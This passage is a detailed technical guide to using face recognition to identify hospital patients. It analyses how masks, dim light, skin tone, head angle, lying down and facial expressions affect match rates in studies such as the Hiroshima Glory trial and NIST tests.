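About 67 of the 73 failures were probably patients lying on their backs, and roughly 57 combined a mask, lying down and closed eyes. A mask and lying down are not enough to explain the failures, since about 5% of masked patients on their backs failed to match when their eyes were open. When their eyes were closed, nearly 30% failed, even though closing the eyes is the mildest of the four changes when it occurs alone.

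The overall rate of 90.8% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a ward. It gives equal weight to eight combinations, including three in which patients almost never failed to match. A sedated patient in a mask would usually be in one of the last two rows, where the match rate was only about 70%. The same patients posed for every combination, and those who failed to match in bright light probably often failed in dim light too, so the 57 failures may come from little more than 30 people.

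When an ordinary face mask is in the way and the patient can safely do without it for a moment, a nurse should probably try lowering it first. Turning up the light for a masked patient lying down with closed eyes would prevent perhaps 3 failures in 100. Lowering the mask would prevent nearly all failures, since there were only 2 in the 800 unmasked pictures.

### How much depends on the threshold

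A lower threshold for masked faces lets more patients through, although Sadahide and colleagues suggest that it contributed to the lower match rate for those faces. If the software had also used a threshold of 0.642 for masked faces, the bell-curve estimate would be about 188 failures out of 800. A hospital whose software has a single threshold, or sometimes fails to detect a mask, could have many more failures than Hiroshima with the same pictures.

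Small changes in the threshold greatly change the number of failures because many masked scores lie close to it. The same estimate gives 37 failures at a threshold of 0.610, 67 at 0.620 and 112 at 0.630.

The exact value of 0.620 depends partly on chance, because the researchers took it from the most similar wrong pair in the same pictures that they then scored. Another 100 patients would have had a different most similar pair. The false match rate was 0% because the researchers chose the thresholds to produce it, so it is not a finding. Proper tests set the threshold on one group of people and measure the errors on another.

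Each threshold is based on about 79,200 wrong-person comparisons. If these had been independent, a new stranger would have about a 1 in 79,200 chance of scoring above the highest of them. But 100 people form only 4,950 different pairs, so the comparisons were less informative than independent ones would have been. Even at 1 in 79,200, a search of a gallery of 200,000 people would return two or three strangers on average, so neither threshold would be safe for finding an unknown patient in a large database.

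The thresholds may be stricter than necessary for checking a patient against a chart, where a false match rate of one in 1,000 is low enough. If wrong-person scores followed a bell curve, the threshold for that rate would be about 0.573 for masked faces. But the highest wrong-person score was 0.620, much higher than a bell curve predicts, so the right threshold is probably somewhat higher. At 0.590, only about 9 of the 800 masked pictures would fail. Glory or the hospital could check the threshold from the individual scores.

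### Who and what the test left out

Sadahide and colleagues excluded anyone who could not open or close their eyes when asked, so all 100 patients were conscious and the "sleeping" ones were only posing. They note that they did not test infants, unconscious people or patients with dementia, for whom face recognition would be especially useful. Unlike some unconscious patients, a cooperative patient with closed eyes keeps their face still and turned towards the camera, and has no tube in their mouth.

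All the patients were Japanese, and most were around 70, so a hospital with a different mix of patients could not copy the two thresholds.

The reference photo was as good as it could be, because the same person took it with the same iPad, in the same room and on the same day as the pictures compared with it. A hospital that used last year's photo, or one from a passport, would start with a score below 0.785. If an older photo lowered every score by 0.010, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold by 0.010, and masked failures would rise from the estimated 67 to 112.

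Even when all 100 patients match in one combination, the true failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 3%.

Glory paid for the study and employed two of its authors, and Sadahide and colleagues obtained the company's approval before presenting the results. The published figures are detailed enough for outsiders to check much of the arithmetic. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the results as "proving its safety and acceptability", but they didn't ask patients or staff what they thought of the system. They also had not yet connected it to medical records, so no mistaken match could have led to the wrong treatment.

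### Results from other hospitals

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Hiroshima experiment. The recent Miami trial by Misra and colleagues did not compare postures, lighting, closed eyes or masks.

The closest follow-up comes from Tsukazaki Hospital in Himeji, where staff scan patients' faces at the entrance to the operating room. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) covers 18,762 eye operations performed after the hospital introduced the system. A face check took 1.13 attempts and 11.8 seconds on average. In roughly 47 operations (0.25%), repeated attempts never produced a good enough picture, and the surgeon decided whether to go ahead. Hitoshi Tabuchi led this study and was also an author of the Hiroshima study, so the two are not independent.

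These figures show that busy staff can take usable pictures of patients arriving for planned surgery, only 3.7% of whom had a general anaesthetic. The check found no wrong-patient errors or near misses, so we can't judge from these figures how well it catches a swapped patient. The hospital tested that before launch with 300 cases, half of them deliberately wrong, and the system made no mistakes.

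An earlier trial shows how much the photographer matters. In *Deep Learning-Based System for Preoperative Safety Management in Cataract Surgery* (Kiuchi, Tanabe and colleagues, 2022), 18 clinicians at Tsukuba University Hospital photographed patients using another Glory product, which compared the pictures with reference photos taken before the day of surgery. Patients were supposed to be unmasked in both photos. The software matched 92.0% of 162 patients at the first attempt and 96.3% after four. Four of the six remaining failures were due to reference photos that showed the patient in a mask or from the side. In the other two, the face was partly outside the new picture.

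The first-attempt failure rate at Tsukuba was therefore 8%, compared with 0.7% for Hiroshima's patients lying in dim light with closed eyes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the software. Still, ordinary mistakes in taking photos seem to have caused more failed matches at Tsukuba than dim light and closed eyes did at Hiroshima, where one careful photographer took the pictures.

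The closest evidence on unconscious patients comes from the children's hospital in Seoul. Jeon and colleagues photographed children while they were awake and then scanned them in the operating room, where the app recognised 31 of them under anaesthetic. The children were much younger than the Hiroshima patients, and the app used a different kind of algorithm.

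## Getting enough light on the face

Light of only 3 to 4 lux did little harm to accuracy in the Hiroshima test, but those patients kept still for a careful photographer. A camera has more trouble compensating for dim light in an ambulance or on a busy ward.

EN 12464-1, the European standard for lighting indoor workplaces, requires 100 lux of general light on a ward, 300 lux for a simple examination and 1,000 lux in an operating theatre, but only 5 lux for observing patients at night. The US purchasing specification for ambulances, KKK-A-1822, requires 35 foot-candles (about 380 lux) on the stretcher. The patient's face may get much less light than these standards require, because surgical lamps point at the wound, and a drape or a paramedic leaning over the stretcher can leave the face in shadow.

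### What poor light does to a picture

Each pixel in a camera counts particles of light (photons), which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one picture to the next:

relative noise = √N / N = 1 / √N

If a pixel on the patient's cheek collects 10,000 photons in Hiroshima's bright room, at 656 lux, its count varies by about 100, or 1%. At 4 lux with the same exposure, it collects only 61 photons and its count varies by about 8, or 13%. Brightening the picture afterwards brightens the noise as well. The noise breaks up the outlines that the detector and the landmarks depend on, and alters the template.

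A camera can instead use a longer exposure. To collect 10,000 photons at 4 lux, it would need 164 times the exposure, so a hundredth of a second would become 1.6 seconds. Phones usually use a much shorter exposure than that, which leaves some noise and some blur. If a patient's head rocks at 10 cm per second in a moving ambulance, it travels 1 cm during an exposure of a tenth of a second. When the software shrinks a face 15 cm wide to 112 pixels, that movement becomes a blur of about 7 pixels, roughly a third of the width of an eye.

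Automatic exposure often adjusts the whole frame to a target average brightness. If there is a window or a large white pillow behind the patient, the camera lowers the exposure and the face comes out dark. A flash at close range can turn the forehead and cheeks white. In both cases the picture loses contrast between the eye sockets and the surrounding skin, and the detector may find no face.

Light from one side, such as a bedside lamp or an open door, leaves half the face in shadow. The detector may still find the face, but the edge of the shadow changes the template. *EventFace* (2026) compared faces in strong side light with reference pictures taken in normal indoor light, and reports that the similarity score from an ordinary colour camera fell to 0.16. For comparison, City Sentinel's threshold is 0.35.

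A colour cast from a warm lamp or a blue monitor usually matters least because it doesn't change the outlines and shadows of the face.

### An early test with a Kinect sensor

In *Implementation of facial recognition with Microsoft Kinect v2 sensor for patient verification*, Silverstein and Snyder (2017) tested how light affects a system designed for radiotherapy patients. The Kinect v2 is a motion sensor with a colour camera and an infrared depth camera. The software located 31 points on the face in three dimensions, calculated the 465 distances between them and compared these with the stored distances. A face counted as a match if the two sets of distances differed by less than 1.61 mm on average.

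This study is the source of an often-cited sensitivity of 96.5% and specificity of 96.7%. The researchers built a database of 39 people, then scanned 37 of them again along with 12 people who were not in it. The software accepted 111 of 115 same-person comparisons (a false non-match rate of 3.5%) and rejected about 5,016 of 5,184 comparisons between different people (a false match rate of 3.2%, or about one in 31). As in Hiroshima, the researchers picked the threshold using the same scans they tested it on, so both error rates are probably too low.

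Neither percentage measures the effect of light, because a lamp above the sensor kept the lighting constant. In a much smaller experiment on light, Silverstein and Snyder scanned two volunteers five times at each of eight levels from 60 to 285 lux, and compared the results with their scans at 285 lux. The average difference rose from 0.40 mm at 285 lux to 0.81 mm at 60 lux for one volunteer, and from 0.35 mm to 1.42 mm for the other. Both results at 60 lux are within the 1.61 mm limit, although the second is close to it.

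For their method of measuring distances between landmarks, the researchers recommended at least 200 lux and the same light at every scan. Hiroshima's neural network worked with about a fiftieth of that light. The Kinect scan was unsuitable for unconscious patients because it took about 30 seconds and people had to turn their heads to both sides, look up and confirm the result with a hand gesture.

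### How current software copes with brightness, contrast and noise

Researchers now usually test the effect of light by altering existing photos in controlled steps. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied 20 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to a standard set of 6,000 pairs of photos. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels for five of the 19 freely available models they tested. "Shot noise" simulates the random arrival of photons.

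| Model | Unaltered | Colour shift | Brightness | Contrast | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (2015) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| AdaFace (2022) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 86.7% |
| TransFace (2023) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| TopoFR (2024) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 94.8% | 81.6% |

Changes in colour and overall brightness barely affect accuracy, but noise greatly reduces it for every model. The brightness test seems to follow an older benchmark that makes pictures lighter, so accuracy may fall more on dark ones. Accuracy on clear photos poorly predicts accuracy on noisy ones. TopoFR, the newest of the five models, is among the most accurate on unaltered photos but the least accurate on photos with shot noise.

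These figures understate the damage, because Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces before adding the noise, whereas a bedside system has to find the face in the noisy picture. Detection was the main problem when the researchers tested three commercial services. With shot noise, Aliyun's service rejected 94% of the samples, iFLYTEK's 85% and Tencent's 63%, often with a message that no face was detected. With altered contrast, the rates were 35%, 18% and 5% respectively.

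With Gaussian noise, Aliyun's service rejected 90% of the samples. It was correct on 99.2% of those it accepted, so it gave a correct answer for only about 10% of all samples.

Averages over five levels also don't show how suddenly accuracy drops. In *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a version of TopoFR on photos of 70 Korean celebrities, most of them aged 60 to 89. It was 99.2% accurate on unaltered photos. As the contrast worsened from level 1 to level 5, accuracy went from 98.3% to 97.5%, 93.9%, 65.2% and finally 52.8%, little better than guessing. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 98.2% at level 1 to 90.7% at level 3 and 64.7% at level 5.

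On the standard photos that Kang and colleagues also used, the same model was still 97.6% accurate at level 4 of the contrast test. Its accuracy collapsed one level sooner on the older Korean faces. The two sets of photos differ in more than age and ethnicity, so the cause is unclear, but a hospital with many elderly patients shouldn't assume that its software will handle changes in contrast as well as published tests suggest.

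Seo and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by letting the network adjust to the damaged pictures as they arrived, with gains of up to 41.5% at the worst levels of damage. However, their method needs batches of pictures (they tested batches of 48 and 256), which a nurse identifying one patient would not have.

### Real photos that are too dark or too bright

Altered photos can't fully imitate a badly exposed one. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses real police photos instead. In its Eclipse test, each same-person pair has one dark photo and one bright one, while each pair of different people has two dark photos or two bright ones. Fifteen models averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with more than 99% on random pairs from the same collection.

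That result overstates the usual effect of bad exposure, because Wu and colleagues used face recognition software to select the hardest pairs. The selection may also explain part of the large difference in scores between men and women. One ArcFace model scored 95.0% for African American men and 93.5% for white men, but 73.3% for African American women and 65.3% for white women. The researchers had far more photos of white women to choose from than of any other group, so they could find harder pairs.

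The reference photo's exposure matters as well. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, measured the brightness of facial skin in police photos of women. In the 1,000 pairs from each racial group whose two photos were most alike in brightness, the average same-person score was higher than in the full collection, by 4.2% for white women and 1.4% for African American women.

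Similar brightness doesn't help if the two photos are both underexposed or both overexposed. Pangelinan and colleagues describe their earlier finding that such pairs produce more false matches between strangers and more false non-matches. Taking reference photos in a dim admission room could therefore make a dark bedside photo more likely to open the wrong patient's record.

### Why dark skin is harder for some cameras and detectors

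Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin. If a patient's cheek reflects a third as much light as a paler patient's, each pixel collects a third as many photons and the relative noise is about 1.7 (√3) times as high. *Equity in Camera Technologies*, a blog post by the camera-test company Imatest, shows a dark-skinned mannequin underexposed in the same light as a pale one. Borek (2024), in *Evaluating Camera Performance in Face Present Scenes with Diverse Skin Tones*, tested video cameras with mannequin heads and AI-generated faces and found that exposure errors and colour shifts were common with darker skin.

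Underexposure is a particular problem for older face detectors such as the Haar cascade, a method in the popular free software library OpenCV. It looks for patterns of light and dark rectangles, such as a band across the eyes that is darker than the cheeks below. In an underexposed face, these differences in brightness are small.

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, found the problem while testing two kiosks for processing travellers. Of 624 volunteers, the first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 and the second failed with 44. The second used OpenCV's Haar cascade. The researchers then ran three free detectors on the pictures from the first kiosk:

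| Detector | Faces missed in kiosk pictures | Estimate for the lightest skin | Estimate for the darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 8.36% | 0.28% | 24.34% |
| Dlib | 4.02% | 0.32% | 5.91% |
| Neural network | 0% | none missed | none missed |

The often-quoted failure rates of 0.28% and 24.34% are estimates from a statistical model, not counts of missed faces. They apply to people at the two extremes of skin lightness who wore no glasses or head covering. The higher estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. Measured skin lightness predicted the failures better than volunteers' self-reported race did. Glasses also raised the Haar cascade's estimated failure rate from 1.8% to 11.9% for someone of average skin lightness.

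In carefully lit enrolment photos of the same people, the Haar cascade missed only 0.32% and the other two detectors missed nobody. A supplier that tested only on such photos would not have noticed the problem. The neural network that missed nobody at the kiosk is several years old, so a hospital has little reason to accept anything worse. It should ask its supplier which detector the product uses, and test the product under the hospital's own lighting.

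Some differences remain even with a better detector. Sirotin (2021), who also worked on the kiosk study, reported that the lightness of the face affected same-person scores in at least 43% of 148 commercial systems. Some newer cameras find the face first and set the exposure for it instead of for the whole scene, which should help. But if the camera's own detector misses a dark face, the camera can't set the exposure for it.

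### What to change first

Given the Hiroshima results, staff can reasonably try one picture of an unmasked patient before they turn on a lamp. If it fails, the photographer can avoid disturbing the patient by standing with their back to the window or drawing the curtain behind the bed. They can also tap the face on the screen, which sets the exposure for it on most phones and tablets. This brightens the face, but the longer exposure makes it more important to hold the camera still.

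Taking several pictures adds only a few seconds for the patient. Averaging nine pictures of a motionless face reduces random noise to a third, because noise falls with the square root of the number of pictures. If the patient is moving, the software can compare each picture separately. It should not simply accept the highest score, because a stranger would also get several chances to match, and with three pictures the false match rate could be up to three times as high.

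More light reduces noise just as more pictures do. Raising the level from 4 to 36 lux gives nine times as many photons and cuts the noise to a third. The higher level is still below the Hiroshima study's limit of 60 lux for a ward at night. A lamp that shines on the wall or ceiling behind the photographer lights the face from the front with few hard shadows. If the only lamp is to one side, moving it towards the front will usually help more than making it brighter. Moving a small lamp from 2 metres to 1 metre away makes its light on the face four times as strong.

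Even soft light may wake a sleeping patient or someone in the next bed. It can be painful for patients with migraine, meningitis or dilated pupils, who may screw up their faces, making the picture harder to match. Staff should warn any patient who might be awake and turn the light up slowly. A flash is the worst choice for these patients, and it can overexpose pale skin.

Near-infrared cameras avoid most of this discomfort. They light the face with light that people can barely see, if at all, so they work in a dark room without waking anyone. But most reference photos are in colour, so the software has to match two different kinds of image. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) compared colour photos with near-infrared and thermal ones. Near-infrared was the easiest to match, probably because it looks much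 like a black-and-white photo, and thermal was the hardest. A recognition model adapted to such comparisons did better than one trained only on colour photos and better than general-purpose AI models that can read images. A hospital that buys near-infrared cameras should therefore ask for software adapted to them, or take a near-infrared reference photo at admission.

Depth cameras like the Kinect's also supply their own infrared light, and measure the shape of the face. Room light can still affect a system that uses a colour camera to find the landmarks, as the Kinect software did. Passport photos and old hospital portraits contain no depth measurements, so depth matching works only for patients the hospital has already scanned with a suitable camera. It could help confirm an inpatient's identity at night, but it is of little use for an unknown patient in an ambulance.

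## Photographing a patient who is lying down or turned away

A nurse who leans over the bed rail to photograph a sleeping patient gets a picture that differs from a passport photo in three ways. The camera is off to one side, so it misses part of the face. The face appears sideways, or upside down if the nurse stands at the head of the bed. Gravity has also shifted the patient's cheeks and jaw. These differences need different remedies, though people often call them all "pose". Moving the camera brings the missing part of the face into view, and rotating the picture turns the face upright, but neither reverses the effect of gravity.

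### How much of the face a turn hides

Yaw means turning the head left or right, pitch means nodding it up or down, and roll means tilting it towards a shoulder. All three describe the face's angle relative to the camera, so moving the camera 30° to the side hides as much of the face as the patient turning 30° away.

Yaw quickly hides the far side of the face. In a simple model, the head is an upright cylinder and the face covers its front half. Turning the head by an angle θ multiplies the distance between the eyes in the picture by cos θ, and the width of the far half of the face by 1 − sin θ.

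| Yaw | Distance between the eyes | Width of the far half of the face |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 15° | 97% | 74% |
| 30° | 87% | 50% |
| 45° | 71% | 29% |
| 60° | 50% | 13% |
| 90° | far eye out of sight | 0% |

Real faces lose a little more than this, because the nose sticks out and covers part of the far cheek and eye. The near half stays in view even at large angles, so the software still has something to match.

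Pitch shortens vertical distances in the same way. With the chin down, the forehead dominates the picture and the brow can hide the eyes. With the chin up, the picture shows the underside of the nose and jaw. Roll, unlike pitch, does not hide any part of the face.

### What alignment can and cannot repair

Alignment works on a flat picture, so it can undo roll completely but cannot bring a hidden cheek into view. It can also make a turned face harder to match. At a yaw of 45°, the eyes appear 71% as far apart as they do from the front. Software that resizes the face using only the distance between the eyes will enlarge it by 41%, which may push the chin or forehead out of the crop.

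Using the nose and mouth as well reduces this error, but the landmarks no longer fit the frontal pattern. If the tip of the nose is 2.5 cm in front of the eyes, a turn of 15° shifts it sideways by about 6 mm relative to them, or about 5 pixels in a face 112 pixels wide.

Current networks handle turned faces mainly because developers train them on pictures taken from many angles. The National Academies also describe an older approach, which fits a two- or three-dimensional model to the face. A three-dimensional model can rotate the face to a frontal view, but it has to fill in the hidden side, often by mirroring the visible one. For a patient whose face droops on one side, the mirrored half would be wrong.

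Older apps rejected pictures taken at too great an angle. The one in Seoul, for example, allowed up to 40° of yaw and 15° of pitch. At 40° of yaw, the eyes appear 23% closer together, so a child's irises would need to be about 39 pixels apart when seen from the front to meet the app's minimum of 30. Grother's limits for the conditions in which face recognition is expected to work are much narrower, at 5° of yaw or pitch in either direction and 8° of roll. The best algorithms now work far outside those limits.

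### NIST's results for turned and tilted faces

NIST added a test of turned faces to its one-to-one evaluation in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST’s new high-angle dataset*. The test compares visa portraits with border photos when the face is turned at least 45° to the side (yaw). The false non-match rates in the table come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of NIST's results as of 19 October 2026 by Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the tests. The median is the middle result in NIST's list of one algorithm per developer.

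| Photos compared | False match rate | Best algorithm | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portrait and border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with yaw of 45° or more | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Turning the face 45° causes about one extra failure in every 1,000 comparisons for the best algorithms and about 30 for the median developer. The medians for ordinary portraits and turned faces may cover somewhat different sets of developers, but the failure rate of Neurotechnology's own algorithm also rises, from 0.19% to 0.96%. The best algorithm is still more accurate on turned faces than the median one is on ordinary portraits, so a hospital that expects awkward angles has a strong reason to choose its software carefully.

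A supplier's headline ranking may not show how well its algorithm recognises turned faces. Biometric Update reports that a new algorithm from the US company ROC came fourth on police mugshots and fifth on pairs of border photos, but 14th on turned faces. Hospitals should ask for the result of the 45° test.

The leaders have improved little on this test since its first year. Paravision's winning result in June 2023 was 0.25%, close to today's best of 0.24%. (The article prints it as "0.0025 percent", apparently by adding a percent sign to a proportion.)

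According to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, the turned pictures in this test are the visa portraits. A hospital would usually have a frontal reference photo and a turned probe instead. Swapping the two doesn't change their cosine similarity, but the quality of the turned picture matters, and visa portraits are generally sharp and well lit. A bedside picture taken at 45° in poor light would probably fail more often than the table suggests.

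False matches also rise with yaw, so a hospital that sets its threshold using only frontal pictures will get more false matches than it planned for when staff photograph patients from the side.

Of the four sets, the kiosk photos come closest to showing steeply pitched faces. The camera sits above a touchscreen and photographs travellers as they look down at the screen. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, which covers NIST's one-to-many results from March 2023, describes most of these faces as pitched down, some by more than 45°. The frame also cuts off some faces, and ceiling lights leave others dark, so pitch accounts for only part of the high error rates.

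### Full profile views

A patient lying on one side with their face to the wall may show the camera only a profile. The latest profile results in Neurotechnology's summaries are from March 2023, and algorithms have probably improved since. NIST used frontal and profile pictures to search a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. In the first two rows below, the threshold was set so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a match. The last two rows used no threshold, and a search failed if the right person was not ranked first.

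| Share of enrolled people missed | Frontal | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm, with threshold | 0.10% | 5.89% |
| Neurotechnology, with threshold | 0.26% | 16.00% |
| Best algorithm, no threshold | 0.08% | 5.17% |
| Neurotechnology, no threshold | 0.10% | 5.81% |

Out of 1,000 enrolled people, the best algorithm would miss 1 if they were photographed from the front and 59 if they were photographed from the side. But NIST noted in 2020 that a few algorithms matched side views to galleries of frontal photos about as well as the best algorithms of 2010 matched frontal photos.

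Neurotechnology's algorithm put the right person first in 94% of profile searches, but in at least 10% of searches that person's score was below the threshold. A side view can therefore give staff a useful lead even when the software reports no match, though they would have to confirm it another way.

These error rates are for a very strict threshold. To return a stranger in only 0.3% of searches of 1.6 million people, the false match rate has to be about two in a billion. A nurse checking a patient against one chart can use a much lower threshold, so fewer profile pictures should fail. But the police took these profiles in a standard set-up with good light, which few wards can provide.

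### When the face is sideways or upside down

A nurse who stands beside the bed and holds a phone upright usually photographs the patient's face rotated 90°. From the head of the bed, the face is upside down. A detector trained only on upright faces can miss the face in either case, even if the picture has all the detail the software needs.

The Haar cascade, which missed many dark faces at the traveller kiosk, also has trouble with faces that aren't frontal. The National Academies call it outdated. *Fast Computation of PERCLOS and Saccadic Ratio* (2015) describes a version for monitoring drowsiness that could handle about 15° of tilt. If it found no face, the program rotated the picture by 30° and 45° in each direction and searched again. That would extend its range to about 60°, but a patient lying across the frame would still be outside it.

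Newer detectors can find a face at any tilt. *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (2018) describes one that examines each possible face in several steps. At each step it flips the picture to bring the face closer to upright, which narrows the range of tilts left to consider. The detector was almost as fast as a similar one for upright faces.

If the hospital's software lacks such a detector, it can try the picture in several orientations. Four quarter turns are enough for a detector that tolerates 45° of tilt either way. One that tolerates only 15° needs twelve turns of 30° each. Rotating the picture takes a fraction of a second and is safer than repositioning the patient.

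Phones normally rotate pictures automatically, using gravity to work out which edge is the top. This fails when the phone is held flat above a bed with its screen facing the ceiling, because gravity then points straight through the screen. The phone may keep its previous orientation, so two pictures of the same patient can come out different ways up. Staff should check the preview and turn the face upright, which also helps anyone comparing the photos by eye.

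Rotating the picture corrects only roll. If the nurse holds the camera 60 cm above the patient's face but 40 cm to one side, the face also has a yaw of about 34° relative to the camera, which remains after the picture is rotated upright.

### What gravity does to the face

To reconstruct a face from a skull, forensic scientists need to know how thick the flesh is over each part of the bone. They learn this from CT and MRI scans, but most people lie on their backs in a scanner, so forensic scientists also study how lying down changes the face. For *Comparison of three-dimensional facial morphology between upright and supine positions*, Bulut, Liu and colleagues (2017) scanned living people both upright and lying down. Researchers commonly lay one such scan over the other and colour each part of the face by the distance between the two surfaces. Others have since worked out corrections to convert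 measurements taken lying down into upright ones.

Differences in head angle can easily distort a comparison of people's faces when they stand and when they lie down. To prevent this, *Structural Characteristics of Facial Sagging* used landmarks at the ear and under the nose to set the head at the same angle for people standing against a wall and lying down. The researchers then measured how far and in which direction the skin moved, and how much cheek volume increased.

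These studies measured the shape of the face, not how well software recognises it. A rough calculation suggests that small shifts in the skin matter less than the camera angle. If cheek skin moved 3 mm across the picture, it would shift by about 2 pixels in a face 112 pixels wide, whereas a 15° turn shifts the tip of the nose by about 5 pixels. When a patient lies on their back, gravity also pulls much of the skin directly away from an overhead camera, so less of the movement shows in the picture. The shading of the cheeks and folds may still change.

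The lower scores of Hiroshima patients who lay on their backs may therefore be partly due to the camera angle, since it is hard to hold a tablet square above someone. Patients lying on their sides scored slightly higher than those on their backs under the same conditions, even though gravity pulled their cheeks across the face. Staff have no reason to roll a patient onto their back just for the photo if the whole face is in view.

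For inpatients, the simplest remedy is to take a second reference photo with the patient lying down. A nurse can take it at admission, once the patient's identity is certain. Gravity will then have changed the face in much the same way in both the reference photo and the bedside photo. Unknown patients in an ambulance won't have this second photo.

### Collars, pillows and heads that stay turned

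A neck collar holds the head still, so the photographer has to move. The collar also covers the chin and part of the jaw, and a tight one can push up the skin of the lower cheeks. The eyes and nose usually remain uncovered. No one should loosen a collar to get a better match.

When a patient lies on their side, a soft pillow can cover the lower eye and cheek. Pressing down the edge of the pillow may uncover them without moving the head. If the cheek is squashed against the pillow, the face has changed shape, and a second picture from the same place is unlikely to help.

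Some large strokes make the eyes, and sometimes the head, turn towards the damaged side of the brain, and the patient may be unable to turn them back. A photographer can still take a nearly frontal picture by standing on the side the face is pointing to.

If only the eyes have turned, the photographer should line up the camera with the nose rather than the gaze. Software that marks the centre of each eye at the pupil may still misplace the face slightly. An eyeball has a radius of about 12 mm, so a 30° sideways gaze moves both pupils about 6 mm, or 4 to 5 pixels in the small picture. The distance between the pupils barely changes, so it gives little indication of the error.

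### Taking the picture at the bedside

The photographer should place the camera where the patient's nose points. For a patient lying flat, that is directly above the face. If the head of the bed is raised by 30°, a camera held 60 cm from the face has to move about 30 cm towards the patient's feet. A thick pillow tips the face further forward, so the camera has to move further.

1. Stand on the side towards which the face is turned, close enough to reach over the patient without leaning on the bed.
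2. Hold the device in both hands, about 60 cm from the face, with the screen parallel to the face. Use a wrist strap if there is one, because a dropped tablet could injure the patient.
3. Check the preview. The nose should be midway between the eyes, the two sides of the face should be about equally wide, and the whole face should be in the frame.
4. Turn the picture upright if the face is sideways or upside down.
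5. Take three pictures, moving the camera a few centimetres between them, and keep the one that is sharpest and most nearly frontal.
6. If none of them matches, correct the most obvious fault and try once more. Then identify the patient another way.

Taking the photograph from closer than 60 cm distorts the face. A nose tip 2.5 cm in front of the eyes looks 14% too large relative to them at 20 cm, but only 4% too large at 60 cm. A modern phone records more than enough detail at 60 cm, so cropping the picture is better than moving closer.

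Small errors in camera position don't matter with good software, but could stop an older app from identifying the patient. The Seoul app's limits would allow a camera held 60 cm above the face to be 50 cm too far to the side, but only 16 cm too far towards the head or feet. With such an app, a nurse standing beside the patient has a much better chance of identifying them than one standing at the foot of the bed.

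Keeping only one picture also avoids the extra false matches that come from comparing several. These extra matches hardly matter when checking a patient against one chart, but a search through many charts needs a stricter threshold if the software compares all three pictures.

An awake patient who can move safely can look at the camera. Staff should not move a patient's head if they suspect a neck injury, if doctors are keeping the head straight to control pressure in the brain, or if the patient has a collar, recent surgery on the neck, skull or eyes, or a breathing tube or a line in the neck that could shift. Patients on ventilators sometimes lie face down with the head to one side, and turning them takes a trained team. If the camera can't reach a usable angle, a wristband or a relative is a better way to identify the patient.

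## Closed eyes, slack faces and expressions of pain

Even a sharp, well-lit photo taken from the front can show a face unlike the one on file. Most people look neutral or smile for their reference photo. Under sedation, the same person has closed eyes and a hanging jaw. In pain, they may lower their brow, wrinkle their nose and squeeze their eyes shut.

### How an expression changes the picture

Facial muscles pull on the skin, so an expression moves some landmarks more than others. A smile that moves the corners of the mouth by 1 cm shifts them by about 6 pixels in a small picture where the eyes are 35 pixels apart. The bridge of the nose and the inner corners of the eyes hardly move.

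Landmarks that move can also disturb the alignment. If a slack jaw lowers the corners of the mouth by 5 mm, software that fits the eyes, nose and mouth to a standard pattern will shrink the whole face by roughly 4% to compensate.

Expressions also change the face's texture. A smile deepens the folds beside the mouth and bares the teeth, a frown adds lines between the eyebrows, and an open mouth adds a dark patch. Border agencies ask for a neutral face for two reasons, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a review for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Wrinkles and squinting can hide features. People can also smile or grimace in many ways, so two neutral photos of someone usually differ less than two expressive ones.

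### Which expressions are hardest to match

Networks learn to discount changes that appear often in their training photos, and most of those photos show neutral or happy faces. In *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition* (2020), Peña, Morales and colleagues used software to label the expressions in six popular collections of face photos. Neutral and happy faces made up 86% to 96% of each collection, sad faces at most 0.3%, and frightened faces at most 0.1%.

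The researchers then tested three recognition models on CFEE, a laboratory collection of 230 people, each photographed once in every expression under even light. They searched with a photo showing one expression and checked whether the person's neutral photo was a closer match than any picture of someone else. The pictures of other people came from CFEE, a second laboratory collection called CK+, and 15,000 celebrity photos from CelebA.

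The table shows how often the neutral photo came first. The last column gives the average distance between the two templates for the most accurate model, LResNet100E-IR trained with the ArcFace rule. A smaller distance means more similar faces.

| Expression in the search photo | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | LResNet100E-IR | Average distance, LResNet100E-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
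| Sad | 94.2% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.54 |
| Surprised | 81.0% | 96.5% | 99.9% | 0.51 |
| Afraid | 83.0% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 0.56 |
| Angry | 80.4% | 97.4% | 100% | 0.59 |
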